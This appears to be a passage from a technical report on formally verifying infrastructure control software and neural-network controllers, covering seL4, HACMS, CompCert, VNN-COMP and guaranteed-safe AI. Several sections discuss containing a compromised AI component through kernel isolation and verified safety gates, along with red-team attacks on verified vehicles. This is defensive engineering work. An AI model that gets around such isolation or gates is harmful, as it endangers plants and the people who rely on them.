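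The pump is either on or off when a cycle begins, each button has two positions, and the level has 101 values, so one cycle has 2 × 2 × 2 × 101 = 808 cases. The tool finds a violation among them. Someone presses start at level 21 and the pump switches on. On the next cycle the level is 19, nobody presses stop, and the pump keeps running because the program checks the level only when someone starts the pump. The engineer adds a last instruction, "if the level is below 20, switch the pump off", and all 808 cases pass.

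If the sensor sticks at 60 while the tank drains to 5, the PLC reads 60 and leaves the pump on, and the pump runs dry. The proof is still valid, because "level" in the specification meant the sensor's reading, not the actual water level.

A more careful model separates the true level *h* from the reading *s*. If the model assumes no relationship between them, the tool immediately returns a counterexample, such as *h* = 5 and *s* = 60. If the engineer assumes that the sensor is never wrong by more than 2 and raises the cut-off to 22, the proof succeeds, because a reading of at least 22 means a true level of at least 20. (A real design would need a further margin for the water drawn during a cycle.) The stuck sensor violates the new assumption, so this proof does not cover it either. The remedy is to change the plant design by adding a second sensor that fails in a different way.

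### Model checking and machine-checked proof

Model checking, the method used on the pump, automatically covers every state that the model can reach. Its great practical advantage is that it can produce a counterexample, a sequence of events that an engineer can replay. Its weakness is that the number of cases multiplies as a system grows. Ten such pumps, each with its own tank and buttons, have 808 to the tenth power, or more than 10^29, combined cases. Modern tools handle many states together instead of one by one, but Draper Laboratory still found that a model could be too complex to check in the time available.

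In a machine-checked proof, a person writes an argument and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. For the corrected pump program, the argument is short: whatever the earlier instructions did, the last instruction switches the pump off if the reading is below 20. The same argument holds whether the sensor has a hundred possible values or a million. However, few people can find such an argument and write it in formal language. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide.

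PLC programs suit model checking because each one repeats a short cycle over a limited set of inputs. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, developed PLCverif for this purpose and uses it on control programs for its own installations. PLCverif translates PLC code into a model, runs an existing model checker on it, and presents any counterexample using the program's own variables. Engineers can state requirements by filling in sentence templates, without having to learn formal logic first.

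A proof about a design is one step further from the plant than a check of the plant's code. In *Formally Verified ZTA Requirements for OT/ICS Environments with Isabelle/HOL*, Nemouchi, Etigowni and colleagues (2023) at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory used the proof assistant Isabelle on a model of a microgrid, a small local grid with its own generator. The model includes the controllers that open and close breakers, the unit that collects their data, a router, a firewall, and the server that holds users' permissions. The team drew its security rules by hand from NIST's guidance on "zero trust", under which being inside the network does not by itself give a user access, and proved that the modelled devices obey them.

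The proof did not cover the generator or the breakers themselves. Nemouchi and colleagues also translated the rules into logic by hand, and they acknowledge that such a translation may not match the original wording. Their result is good evidence that a microgrid's design can satisfy strict access rules, but it does not show whether the software inside a purchased breaker controller follows that design. It also does not show how many serious flaws proofs find in plants already running, which is the figure that would matter most to a utility.

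### The seL4 kernel

The best-known proof about a complete piece of working software concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the processor and decides which programs can use which memory and devices. If an attacker takes over the kernel, no other protection on that computer is reliable.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the original kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, which is written directly in the processor's instructions. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of verified code. Fisher and colleagues later put the proof at about 480,000 lines, probably because the seL4 team kept adding properties. They report that the kernel took two person-years to design and write and 11 to prove correct, with nine more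 spent researching and improving the proof tools.

The central theorem proves functional correctness, meaning that the C code does only what the specification permits. This rules out several common programming errors, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory and may let an attacker insert code. According to the seL4 project, further proofs show that the processor's instructions match the C code, and that a program running on the kernel cannot change another's data, interfere with its resources or obtain its confidential information without authorisation. Not every version of the kernel has all these proofs.

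*seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2010) lists what the original proof assumed, which was that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code were all correct. The later proof about the processor's instructions removed the assumption about the compiler for the versions it covers. The security theorems also depend on the engineer setting up the system correctly. If she gives two programs that should be isolated permission to write to each other's memory, the kernel will let them.

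The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in its verified code since it completed the functional correctness proof in 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, and defects in versions without proofs, such as the multicore version. This is the project's own record, but it is fairly credible because the code is public and any user could contradict it.

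### Isolating a compromised AI component

Suppose a water utility uses an AI to propose chlorine doses, and the AI runs on the same computer as the program that sends doses to the PLC. On an ordinary operating system, an attacker who takes over the AI software might exploit a kernel flaw, gain administrator rights and rewrite the dosing program.

With seL4, each program runs in its own partition and can use memory, a device or a message channel only if it holds a "capability" for it. A capability is a permission that the kernel stores and programs cannot forge. The engineer gives the AI capabilities for its own memory and one channel to the dosing program, but not for the network card that connects to the PLC. An attacker who controls the AI completely can then send messages to the dosing program, but cannot alter that program or command the PLC directly.

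If the dosing program accepts any number, the attacker can still request a dangerous dose, and the kernel will deliver the request because the AI is allowed to make it. The dosing program therefore needs a safety gate, and the kernel must prevent the AI from changing or bypassing it. Isolation also doesn't stop an intruder who reaches the PLC by another route, as the attackers did through cellular modems in July 2026.

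Language models usually run on machines with many processor cores, but the multicore version of seL4 has no proof. These machines usually also have a graphics processor, which may write directly to memory and bypass the kernel unless other hardware restricts it. It would probably be simpler to run the AI on a separate computer and use the verified kernel on the small machine that receives its requests.

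### HACMS: attacks on verified vehicles

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested a very similar arrangement in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. Researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles using formal methods, and a red team led by Draper Laboratory tried to break in. The attackers had the source code and design documents but no physical access, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

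Fisher and colleagues report that the red team found serious vulnerabilities in every original vehicle within six weeks. The team took control of a small quadcopter in mid-flight and locked out the legitimate operator. The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and proved, among other things, that it discards every malformed or unauthenticated message. The red team spent another six weeks attacking the rebuilt quadcopter and could not break in.

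In the programme's second phase, the quadcopter had one computer for flight control and another for communications and flight plans. The researchers put the second computer's security-critical code, including the code for communicating with the ground station, in one seL4 partition and ordinary Linux camera software in another. They set up Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two people, in a similar way. The red team started with administrator rights in the Linux partition, as if it had already compromised the camera software. It destroyed that software, in one test while the quadcopter was flying, but could not leave the partition or disturb the flight. An AI component in place of the camera software would be confined in the same way. This is the strongest experimental evidence for isolation by a verified kernel, because the attackers already controlled software inside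 the system when the test began.

Draper Laboratory's final report credits the programme with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important attacks, but found that vulnerabilities remained at the end. One aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in, because the specification did not match what people wanted. The red team could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the specification modelled its braking poorly. Other weaknesses were in communications, much of which DARPA had excluded from the programme early. Non-expert users also misused the verification tools and believed they had guarantees that the tools did not give.

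The two accounts are compatible, since the partition test had a narrower scope than the final assessment of whole vehicles. Draper Laboratory's summary does not give a count for each kind of weakness, which makes their relative importance harder to judge. The ground vehicle's fault is serious, though, because it let an attacker cause a collision.

We also cannot tell from HACMS how much of the improvement came from proof. The original quadcopter had no security, so adding authentication and a better structure would have stopped some attacks even without proofs. A fair comparison would include a quadcopter that good engineers had rebuilt with conventional methods. DARPA says that parts of the US government and some defence and commercial companies have since adopted the tools, but adoption does not measure their effect on security.

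### Csmith: tests of a verified compiler

Compilers allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can run the same test on verified and conventional ones. A compiler translates a programmer's code into the processor's instructions, and if it makes an error, a proof about the original code may not hold for those instructions. This risk also applies to PLC programs, which usually pass through the manufacturer's own compiler.

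*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their results. If one result differed from the rest, the compiler that produced that version probably had a bug. Over three years, they reported 325 bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning.

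One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source code requires. Yang and colleagues found six wrong-code bugs in its front end, which reads the C code and was not then part of the proof. Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The next tool in the chain rejected the resulting code, so neither of those two bugs silently produced a faulty program.

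The compilers differed most clearly in their middle stages, which rearrange code to make it faster. The researchers found 49 bugs in these stages of GCC and 75 in those of LLVM, but no wrong-code bugs in those of CompCert after about six years of processor time. CompCert had an easier task because it performs fewer optimisations, and the programs it compiles run about 12 percent slower than GCC's at a common setting. But this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

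CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to the findings. According to a comment on *Trust, But Verify*, a blog post by Csmith co-creator Regehr, Csmith later found missing cases that made a newer version of CompCert stop with an internal error. That is a nuisance, but it is much safer than producing a wrong program without the programmer knowing.

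### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Utilities often run several servers so that one can take over when another fails, and the servers have to agree on the data. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes of software for coordinating servers, all with machine-checked proofs. The researchers reviewed the code, deliberately disrupted the network and file system, and spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules by which servers reach agreement. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

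| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the verified part and the network or disk | 11 | Verdi treated part of a request as the whole request and crashed |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool overlooked a crash of the prover and reported that any program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | With IronFleet's protection against duplicate requests switched off, the proof still passed |

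The duplicate-request bug would matter in a water plant, where running a command to add one dose of chlorine twice would add two doses. IronFleet's developers disputed that it was a bug, because they had never meant the specification to guarantee that each request runs only once. The disagreement shows that two competent groups can read one specification differently, which is a risk for any utility that buys verified software.

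Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in everyday use. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger, have more features and have many users to report faults. The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still impressive after such a long search, though three prototypes are a small sample.

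### What proof removes and what remains

These studies support the claim that proof can remove whole classes of flaw from the code it covers. Random tests found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages, and a long search found no protocol bugs in the three distributed systems. Most of the surviving bugs in the distributed systems were in code that handles networks and disks, which the proofs did not cover. Unverified systems have bugs there too, so the claim that proof moves the risk to specifications and interfaces is less accurate. Only errors in specifications and verification tools are risks that the method introduces.

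The part of a system that the proof does not cover can also be small. In the distributed systems, the specification, shim layer and auxiliary tools typically came to a few hundred lines, while each whole system had 20,000 to 54,000. Fonseca's team wrote tests for these parts that automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. A utility that buys a verified component should therefore spend most of its testing effort on the component's connections and on whether the specification describes the plant correctly.

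However, many serious flaws in infrastructure are in the places these proofs do not cover. The HACMS ground vehicle crashed because of a wrong assumption about its brakes, and the pump ran dry because of one about its sensor. The attackers of July 2026 got in through exposed connections. Proof would be most valuable in a safety gate, an isolating kernel or a call router, which are small, seldom change and have to work every time. It is a poor first priority for a utility whose PLCs are still on the public internet.

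### AI-written proofs and their cost

Proofs are expensive mainly because experts write them by hand, and language models may reduce that work. A proof assistant checks every step a model proposes, so a mistaken proof wastes computing time but isn't accepted. This makes writing proofs a much safer use of language models than control, where a mistaken output can reach the machinery.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, trained a language model to suggest the next step of a proof. Isabelle checks each suggestion, and other tools repair rejected steps, discard dead ends and try to prove what remains. The system proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. An earlier system had proved 88 of 1,077, or about 8 percent. The new system also reduced experts' proof-writing effort by 71.1 percent on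 average.

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model designed to be small enough to run on a company's own computers, for firms that can't send confidential code to an outside service. The model writes a whole proof in one attempt and explains each step. It proved 51.67 percent of 660 seL4 theorems and 53.88 percent of 451 theorems from three other security-related projects. GPT-4 proved 27.06 percent of a different set of 340 seL4 theorems. These rates can't be ranked directly because the theorem sets differ.

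Success rates probably overstate the work saved. Many theorems are easy, and He and colleagues note that nearly 40 percent of those in one earlier seL4 benchmark needed only a one-line proof. Human experts had also chosen which theorems to state and built the library of smaller results that the models used. The seL4 proofs have been public for years, so the underlying models may have been trained on some of them, even though Zhang and colleagues kept the test theorems out of their own training data. General-purpose models did worse in a small trial by He's team, in which Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both failed to prove one seL4 theorem that experts had proved in three steps. But one theorem is very little evidence, and developers have since released stronger models.

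If the 71.1 percent saving applied to all 11 person-years spent proving seL4, about three would remain. This estimate is optimistic because those years included finding the right properties as well as writing the proofs. Neither paper gives the saving in money. Utilities may benefit more from easier maintenance, since vendors update their products often and a change to verified code can break its proof. If a model could repair most broken proofs overnight, a vendor would have less reason to abandon verification after the first release.

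Making proofs easier to produce would also make the parts that people still have to check more important. Experts who write a proof by hand often notice that a rule is too weak or an assumption is false, and they may lose that chance when a model writes the proof. An automated system that tries thousands of proofs is also more exposed to faults like the one in IronFleet, where a tool reported success after the prover had crashed. Engineers can guard against such faults by regularly submitting programs they know are wrong and checking that the tool rejects them.

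## Proofs about neural-network controllers

A proof tool could check the pump program in the previous section because an engineer had written its safety rule as a line of code, but a trained neural network has no such line. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. Each layer of neurons passes its results to the next, and the last layer produces the output. The code for this is very short. In a neural controller that CERN tested for a cooling tower, one layer takes seven lines of PLC code.

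An engineer could prove that those seven lines never crash, but the proof would apply equally to a good controller and a dangerous one, because the behaviour depends on the stored numbers, or weights. A training program adjusted these until the outputs matched a set of examples, and no single weight represents a rule such as "stop the pump when the tank is low". Engineers often lack a complete specification too, because they tend to choose machine learning for tasks they can't reduce to rules. They can still state a few limits that any acceptable network must respect, and try to prove that a particular network respects them.

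### Guarantees for one step and over time

*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) reviews the available methods and divides the provable properties into two groups. Static properties concern the network alone and have the form "for every input in this range, the output stays in that range". One such proof covers infinitely many inputs. Feedback properties concern the network and the plant together, because each output changes the plant and therefore the next input.

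A static guarantee may not be enough to keep a water tank from overflowing. Suppose the tank's level *L* runs from 0 to 100. Every minute, a network chooses an inflow *u* and the town draws an amount *d* between 2 and 5, so the next level is *L* + *u* − *d*. A tool might prove the static guarantee that *u* never exceeds 6, whatever the level. But a half-full tank that gains 6 and loses 2 every minute will still overflow within 13 minutes.

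To prove safety over time, the engineer can look for a range that the level never leaves once it is inside, such as 20 to 90. If the town draws the maximum of 5, the level stays at 20 or above only if *u* is at least 25 − *L*. If the town draws the minimum of 2, the level stays at 90 or below only if *u* is at most 92 − *L*. So the tool has to prove that

25 − *L* ≤ *u* ≤ 92 − *L*

for every level from 20 to 90. If it succeeds, the level is still in the range after one minute, and the same argument applies to the next minute and every minute after that. A question about the whole future has become a question about one step, which tools for static properties can answer.

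Barrier functions extend this idea to plants with many interacting variables. A barrier function is a formula that separates safe states from unsafe ones, with a boundary that the controlled plant can't cross. Fink and colleagues report that finding a valid one for a large network is still a research problem. The alternative is to calculate every state the plant could reach after one step, then two, and so on. This usually gives a guarantee only for a limited number of steps, and the calculated set tends to include states that the real plant could never reach, so a tool may fail to prove that a safe controller is safe.

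### A worked example with two neurons

Most networks that people verify use a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(*z*) = max(*z*, 0). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. A ReLU neuron is therefore either on, passing its total forward, or off, outputting 0.

Suppose a network sets a chemical dose from two sensor readings, x1 and x2, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It has two neurons:

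- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

The output is the dose, y = h1 + h2. The largest dose the plant allows is 1, so the specification is that y ≤ 1 for every possible pair of readings.

The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network. The totals x1 + x2 − 1 and x1 − x2 both lie between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 both lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits gives only y ≤ 2, which is too weak because the method ignores that both neurons receive the same sensor values. The neurons cannot both output 1 at the same time, since h1 = 1 requires x2 = 1 and h2 = 1 requires x2 = 0.

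Splitting the problem into on and off cases recovers the missing information, because within each case the network is just a sum.

| h1 | h2 | Formula for y | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | x1 + x2 − 1 | 1 |
| Off | On | x1 − x2 | 1 |
| On | On | (x1 + x2 − 1) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 − 1 | 1 |

The four cases cover everything the network can do, so they prove that y ≤ 1. The bound is exact, since y equals 1 whenever x1 is 1. If the plant's dose limit had been 0.9, the same analysis would have produced a counterexample, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5.

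### The mixed-integer encoding

To automate this, a tool can hand the network to a standard optimisation program. It writes t1 for the total x1 + x2 − 1 and adds a switch r1, which must be either 0 or 1. Four inequalities then describe the first neuron exactly:

- h1 ≥ t1
- h1 ≥ 0
- h1 ≤ t1 + (1 − r1)
- h1 ≤ r1

When r1 is 1, the first and third inequalities force h1 to equal t1, so the neuron is on. When r1 is 0, the second and fourth force h1 to be 0. The second neuron has the same kind of inequalities, with its own switch, r2. A solver then searches for the largest possible h1 + h2. This problem is called a mixed-integer linear program because its relationships are all straight-line and its switches must be whole numbers.

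The program can cover all four settings with three cases. It first lets the switches take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easier but gives a bound that is too high, here 1.5. It then sets r1 to 0, and the bound falls to 1, so that half of the problem needs no further work. With r1 at 1 the bound is still 1.5, so the program splits again on r2, and both halves give 1. This procedure, called branch and bound, is the core of most of the leading tools.

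In the worst case, every extra neuron doubles the number of cases to check. Ten neurons have 1,024 on/off combinations, and 150 have more than 10^45. Tools stay practical by showing early on that many neurons are always on or always off over the range of inputs being checked, so they don't have to consider both cases for those neurons. This is easier when the range is narrow, so a proof about small changes around one reading may take seconds, while a proof about all possible readings may never finish.

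### Networks that judge whether a grid is safe

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, used this encoding on power-system networks, and believed they were the first to do so. Their networks advised operators and did not control equipment. Each one looked at a planned pattern of generation and demand and classified it as safe or unsafe, mainly according to whether the grid would stay within its limits if one of a list of lines failed. In the 14-bus case, the grid also had to settle down after small disturbances. (A bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect.)

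The researchers searched for adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that make a network give a wrong answer. They measured each change as a share of the input's full range. They checked every suspicious case against a conventional grid calculation, because a small change can also move the grid itself from safe to unsafe.

| Test grid | Inputs | Neurons | Accuracy on test data | Adversarial examples found in the test data |
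|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses, simplified power flow | 4 | 150 | 97.8% | 2.9% of cases, with changes up to 10% |
| 162 buses, simplified power flow | 17 | 400 | 99.4% | 4.3% of cases, with changes up to 10% |
| 14 buses, full power flow and stability | 4 | 150 | 99.8% | Three cases described, with changes up to 1% |
| 162 buses, full power flow and uncertain supply and demand | 29 | 300 | 90.5% | 31.6% of cases, with changes up to 1% |

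The accuracy figures alone would have misled an operator. In the 14-bus test, only 15 of the 1,500 cases were safe, so a program that classified every case as unsafe would have been 99.0 percent accurate. In the hardest test, the network classified 609 of 13,944 unsafe cases as safe, even before anyone altered an input. This is a serious flaw because an operator who relied on the network could miss a real danger.

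Run times depended heavily on how the researchers trained the network. One question about the 9-bus grid took 473 seconds on a laptop, and a technique meant to speed up the search increased this to 818. The researchers then retrained the network with 80 percent of its weights set to zero, which reduced its accuracy by half a percentage point and cut the time for the same question to about two seconds. On the 162-bus grid, the solver had not finished with the ordinary network after 50 minutes but took 22 seconds with the one that had most of its weights set to zero. A utility that wants a network whose behaviour can be proved should therefore ask for one before training begins.

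The same 9-bus question also shows the limits of such a proof. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis asked how far all the inputs could rise from zero before the network might stop classifying them as safe. For the thinned-out network, the proven figure was 32.7 percent of the full range, but the grid was safe only up to about 31.7 percent. The proof was correct about the network's behaviour, but the network classified some unsafe inputs just above the grid's limit as safe.

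The researchers used the faults the search found to improve the network. They added 1,152 adversarial examples to the 9-bus training data and trained again, which raised accuracy on unseen cases from 97.8 to 99.5 percent and cut the share of cases with an adversarial example from 2.9 to 0.9 percent.

Larger grids remain difficult to verify formally because the computation required rises steeply with the size of the system. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) describes a neural-network method for judging stability, and its developers therefore used tests instead of proofs for medium-sized grids. They fed the failures they found back into training, as the Danish researchers had done. This can produce a good network, but without a proof nobody knows which failures the tests missed.

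### A neural controller on a PLC at CERN

Of these studies, the one closest to a working water plant comes from CERN, where cooling towers chill water for the Large Hadron Collider. A conventional controller can find the cheapest way to keep the water within its temperature limits, but the calculation needs more memory and computing power than a PLC has. CERN's engineers therefore trained a small network, with four hidden layers of eight neurons each, to imitate it. The network takes three temperatures as input, selects one of three operating modes and sets the fan speed.

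In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (2023), Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues checked a preliminary version that was not running the towers. They used PLCverif, which CERN had built for ordinary control programs, directly on the network's PLC code. They then compared PLCverif with Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, and nnenum, a specialist network verifier.

In ventilation mode the fan should run at 60 to 100 percent of full speed, but the checks found that the network chose speeds outside that range at some temperatures. The network could also leave ventilation mode when all the temperatures rose, which is the opposite of what a cooling tower needs. The researchers replayed a fan-speed counterexample in the manufacturer's PLC simulator and got the same wrong behaviour, so the fault was not an artefact of the verification tool. Other checks confirmed that each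 mode was reachable and that a calculation at risk of overflow never overflowed.

PLCverif took 2,469 seconds on the fan-speed rule, and Z3 took 1,049. The specialist verifier took less than a second on the questions it could handle, but it could not express that rule because it accepted only networks with one output, and the rule links two outputs. The researchers also had to translate the weights by hand and leave out the network's final functions.

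With temperatures limited to one decimal place, the three inputs had only 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 combinations, and the researchers used brute force to test every one against all the rules in 288 seconds. Testing every combination gives the same assurance as a proof if the real inputs are rounded in the same way, but a small increase in the number of inputs or values makes it impossible.

### The size of network that tools can handle

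Developers of verification tools compare them at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, where organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 13 tools and more than 3,600 questions.

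The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and constants). Its size could overstate what the tools can prove, because the organisers set only 18 questions about it, and some allowed a change to only one pixel. A fairer measure is how many questions the best tool answered as the networks and input ranges grew.

| Networks in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Answered by the best tool |
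|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates that a controlled system stays safe | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters affects how hard a network is to verify less than one might expect. Tools handled image generators with up to 68 million parameters because only five inputs varied, but they left a fifth of the questions about much smaller classifiers unanswered. This difference is partly due to how the organisers chose the questions, since the designers of the CIFAR-100 set had removed the easy ones.

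These results are encouraging for the kind of network that would fit on a PLC. The first row of the table is especially relevant because its questions concern a controller and a plant together, as with the water tank. However, the plants are textbook problems with at most six variables, and a treatment works has many more. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that another annual contest, ARCH-COMP, has a separate category for networks that control a modelled plant.

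VNN-COMP also includes neural networks for power grids, contributed by researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory. These networks predict the solution to optimal power flow, the problem of finding how each generator should run to meet demand within the grid's limits. They have between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters and up to 402 inputs. The tools must prove that, when demand varies around a known case, the predicted settings do not break four kinds of limit by more than a set tolerance: the balance of power at each bus, the flow on each line, the output of each generator, and the voltage. This is close to what a grid operator would want to know, but the contributors admit that the variations in demand don't exactly follow physical laws.

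Language models are far beyond what current tools can verify, partly because they are built from components called transformers, which are hard to verify. The designers of the competition's image-classifying transformers reduced the number of layers, leaving networks of at most 76,000 parameters. A language model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is about 90,000 times as large. Some of the image generators also contain transformers and have at least 500,000 parameters, but only five of their inputs vary. Language models also lack a specification to prove, since nobody has a formula for a good answer to an operator's question.

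The tools make mistakes. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 returned at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One had 955 such results because of a last-minute bug, another had 94, and the winner had one. The second-place tool had none, although Anthropic's AI coding assistant, Claude Code, wrote it over two months. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a long-term goal, that tools produce proofs that separate software can check. Until they do, a utility would be wise to run two unrelated tools on the same question and investigate any disagreement.

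### How a valid proof can miss a real failure

Most proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. A common format for network weights, 32-bit floating point, keeps only about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, the next number it can store is 8 higher. Suppose a network calculates

y = 1 − (ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000)

for a reading x between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic the two large numbers cancel and y = 1 − x, so a tool can prove that the dose y falls to zero as x rises to 1. On the real machine, x disappears in the rounding, the bracket is always 0 and y is always 1. The plant gives the maximum dose at every reading, and the proof contains no mistake in its algebra.

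Trained networks seldom contain numbers this extreme, but smaller rounding errors can still matter near a boundary. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) searched systematically for inputs that exploit these errors, and found some that a network misclassified even though a verifier had declared the network robust for those inputs. An attacker who can choose the inputs precisely could do the same. An attacker who supplies the network could also design its weights to make the verifier give a wrong result.

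The competition's organisers have also had to deal with rounding. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny margin, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. In 2026 they required the input to satisfy the specification exactly, and put counterexamples whose output missed by up to 0.0001 into a separate category. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference calculation is rounded, so the results in the closest cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

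Engineers have two reasonable defences against rounding error. They can verify the PLC code using the PLC's own number formats, as CERN did with PLCverif, although this makes verification slower. Or they can prove a stricter limit than the plant needs. If the dose must not exceed 1 and rounding can never add more than 0.001, a proof that y ≤ 0.99 leaves plenty of room. This second approach requires a separate calculation of the maximum rounding error.

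A proof also applies only to a specified range of inputs. In CERN's checks, one of the temperatures could vary only between 20 and 25 degrees. If a heatwave or a faulty sensor produced a reading of 27, the network would still give an answer, but the proof would not cover it. The PLC can guard against this with a few lines of ordinary code that hand control to a conventional program whenever a reading leaves the proven range. This guard would not detect false readings that an attacker sends within the range.

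Feedback proofs also depend on an accurate model of the plant. The water-tank proof assumed that the town never draws more than 5 a minute. If a main bursts and the town draws 10, a tank at level 20 with an inflow of 5 falls to 15 within a minute, which is below the proven limit. Pumps wear, pipes clog and operators replace valves, so the model may become inaccurate after the proof is written. Someone has to keep comparing its predictions with the plant's measurements.

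Finally, people have to agree on the specification. Fink and colleagues describe a process in which a safety engineer names the hazard, a control engineer turns it into limits on the plant, and a specialist in formal methods writes those limits as logic. The three use different vocabularies, often misunderstand each other, and often have to repeat the process several times. Regulation is another obstacle. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, does not cover neural networks, so even a utility with a proof about its network would have no established way to use that network as its safety controller.

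### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want guarantees of this sort for much more capable AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the tank example, the equation for the next level is the world model, the range from 20 to 90 is the specification, and the proof tool is the verifier. The guarantee can also be probabilistic, such as a proven upper limit on the chance of an overflow in a year.

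The main argument for the proposal is that testing can't provide enough assurance where a single failure would be catastrophic, because a capable system may behave differently in a situation that nobody tested. Society already expects designers of aircraft and nuclear plants to show by analysis that serious accidents are very unlikely, and the proposal would extend this expectation to AI developers. AI could also do much of the laborious work of building world models and writing proofs. Language models have recently succeeded at proving theorems about seL4, which makes this part of the case more plausible than it was in 2024.

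Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million to develop the idea in a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme originally planned to build tools for writing world models and specifications, train AI that produces solutions together with proofs, and try the result in areas such as power grids. Its emphasis appears to have shifted towards the mathematical tools and away from training a dedicated AI. It does not seem to have produced a guarantee for a working grid or water plant yet, so it has not shown that the approach works in practice.

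Critics reply that the physical world can't be specified well enough for such guarantees to mean much. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that its link to the world depends on models and measurements that are never complete. The problem is manageable for a tank, whose behaviour can be described by one equation. It is much harder for a system that gives advice, writes software or deals with the public, because its effects depend on what people do next, and "do no harm" has no agreed mathematical form. In the HACMS programme, even expert teams modelled the braking of a single ground vehicle so poorly that attackers could crash it.

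Critics also object that the models are too large, and the competition results support them. If tools can't answer a fifth of the questions about image classifiers with under four million parameters, they won't prove anything useful about the inside of a large language model in the near future. Faster computers would help only a little, since the number of cases can double with each neuron.

Supporters of the proposal have a good answer to this second point, which is that engineers can verify a small safety gate instead of the model. For the tank, the gate would read the level and check that the inflow lies between 25 − *L* and 92 − *L*. If it does not, the gate would substitute the nearest value that does. Existing tools can completely verify these few lines of ordinary code, and the proof stays valid regardless of the AI's size, how it was trained or who has taken control of it. A verified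 kernel such as seL4 could stop the AI from altering the gate.

This answer does less to meet the first objection. The gate still relies on an accurate level sensor and a correct limit on demand, so the burst main would defeat it just as it defeated the proof about the network. But engineers only have to get one equation and two limits right, instead of a description of everything the AI might affect. That seems achievable for pumps, valves and chemical doses, where the physics is well known and the operating manual already gives the limits. For a power grid, the gate would have to predict flows across hundreds of lines from a state estimate that may be wrong, so it would no longer be small. For an AI that answers emergency calls, there is no formula a gate could use to decide whether a caller is in danger.

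## Experiments with independent safety checks on AI commands

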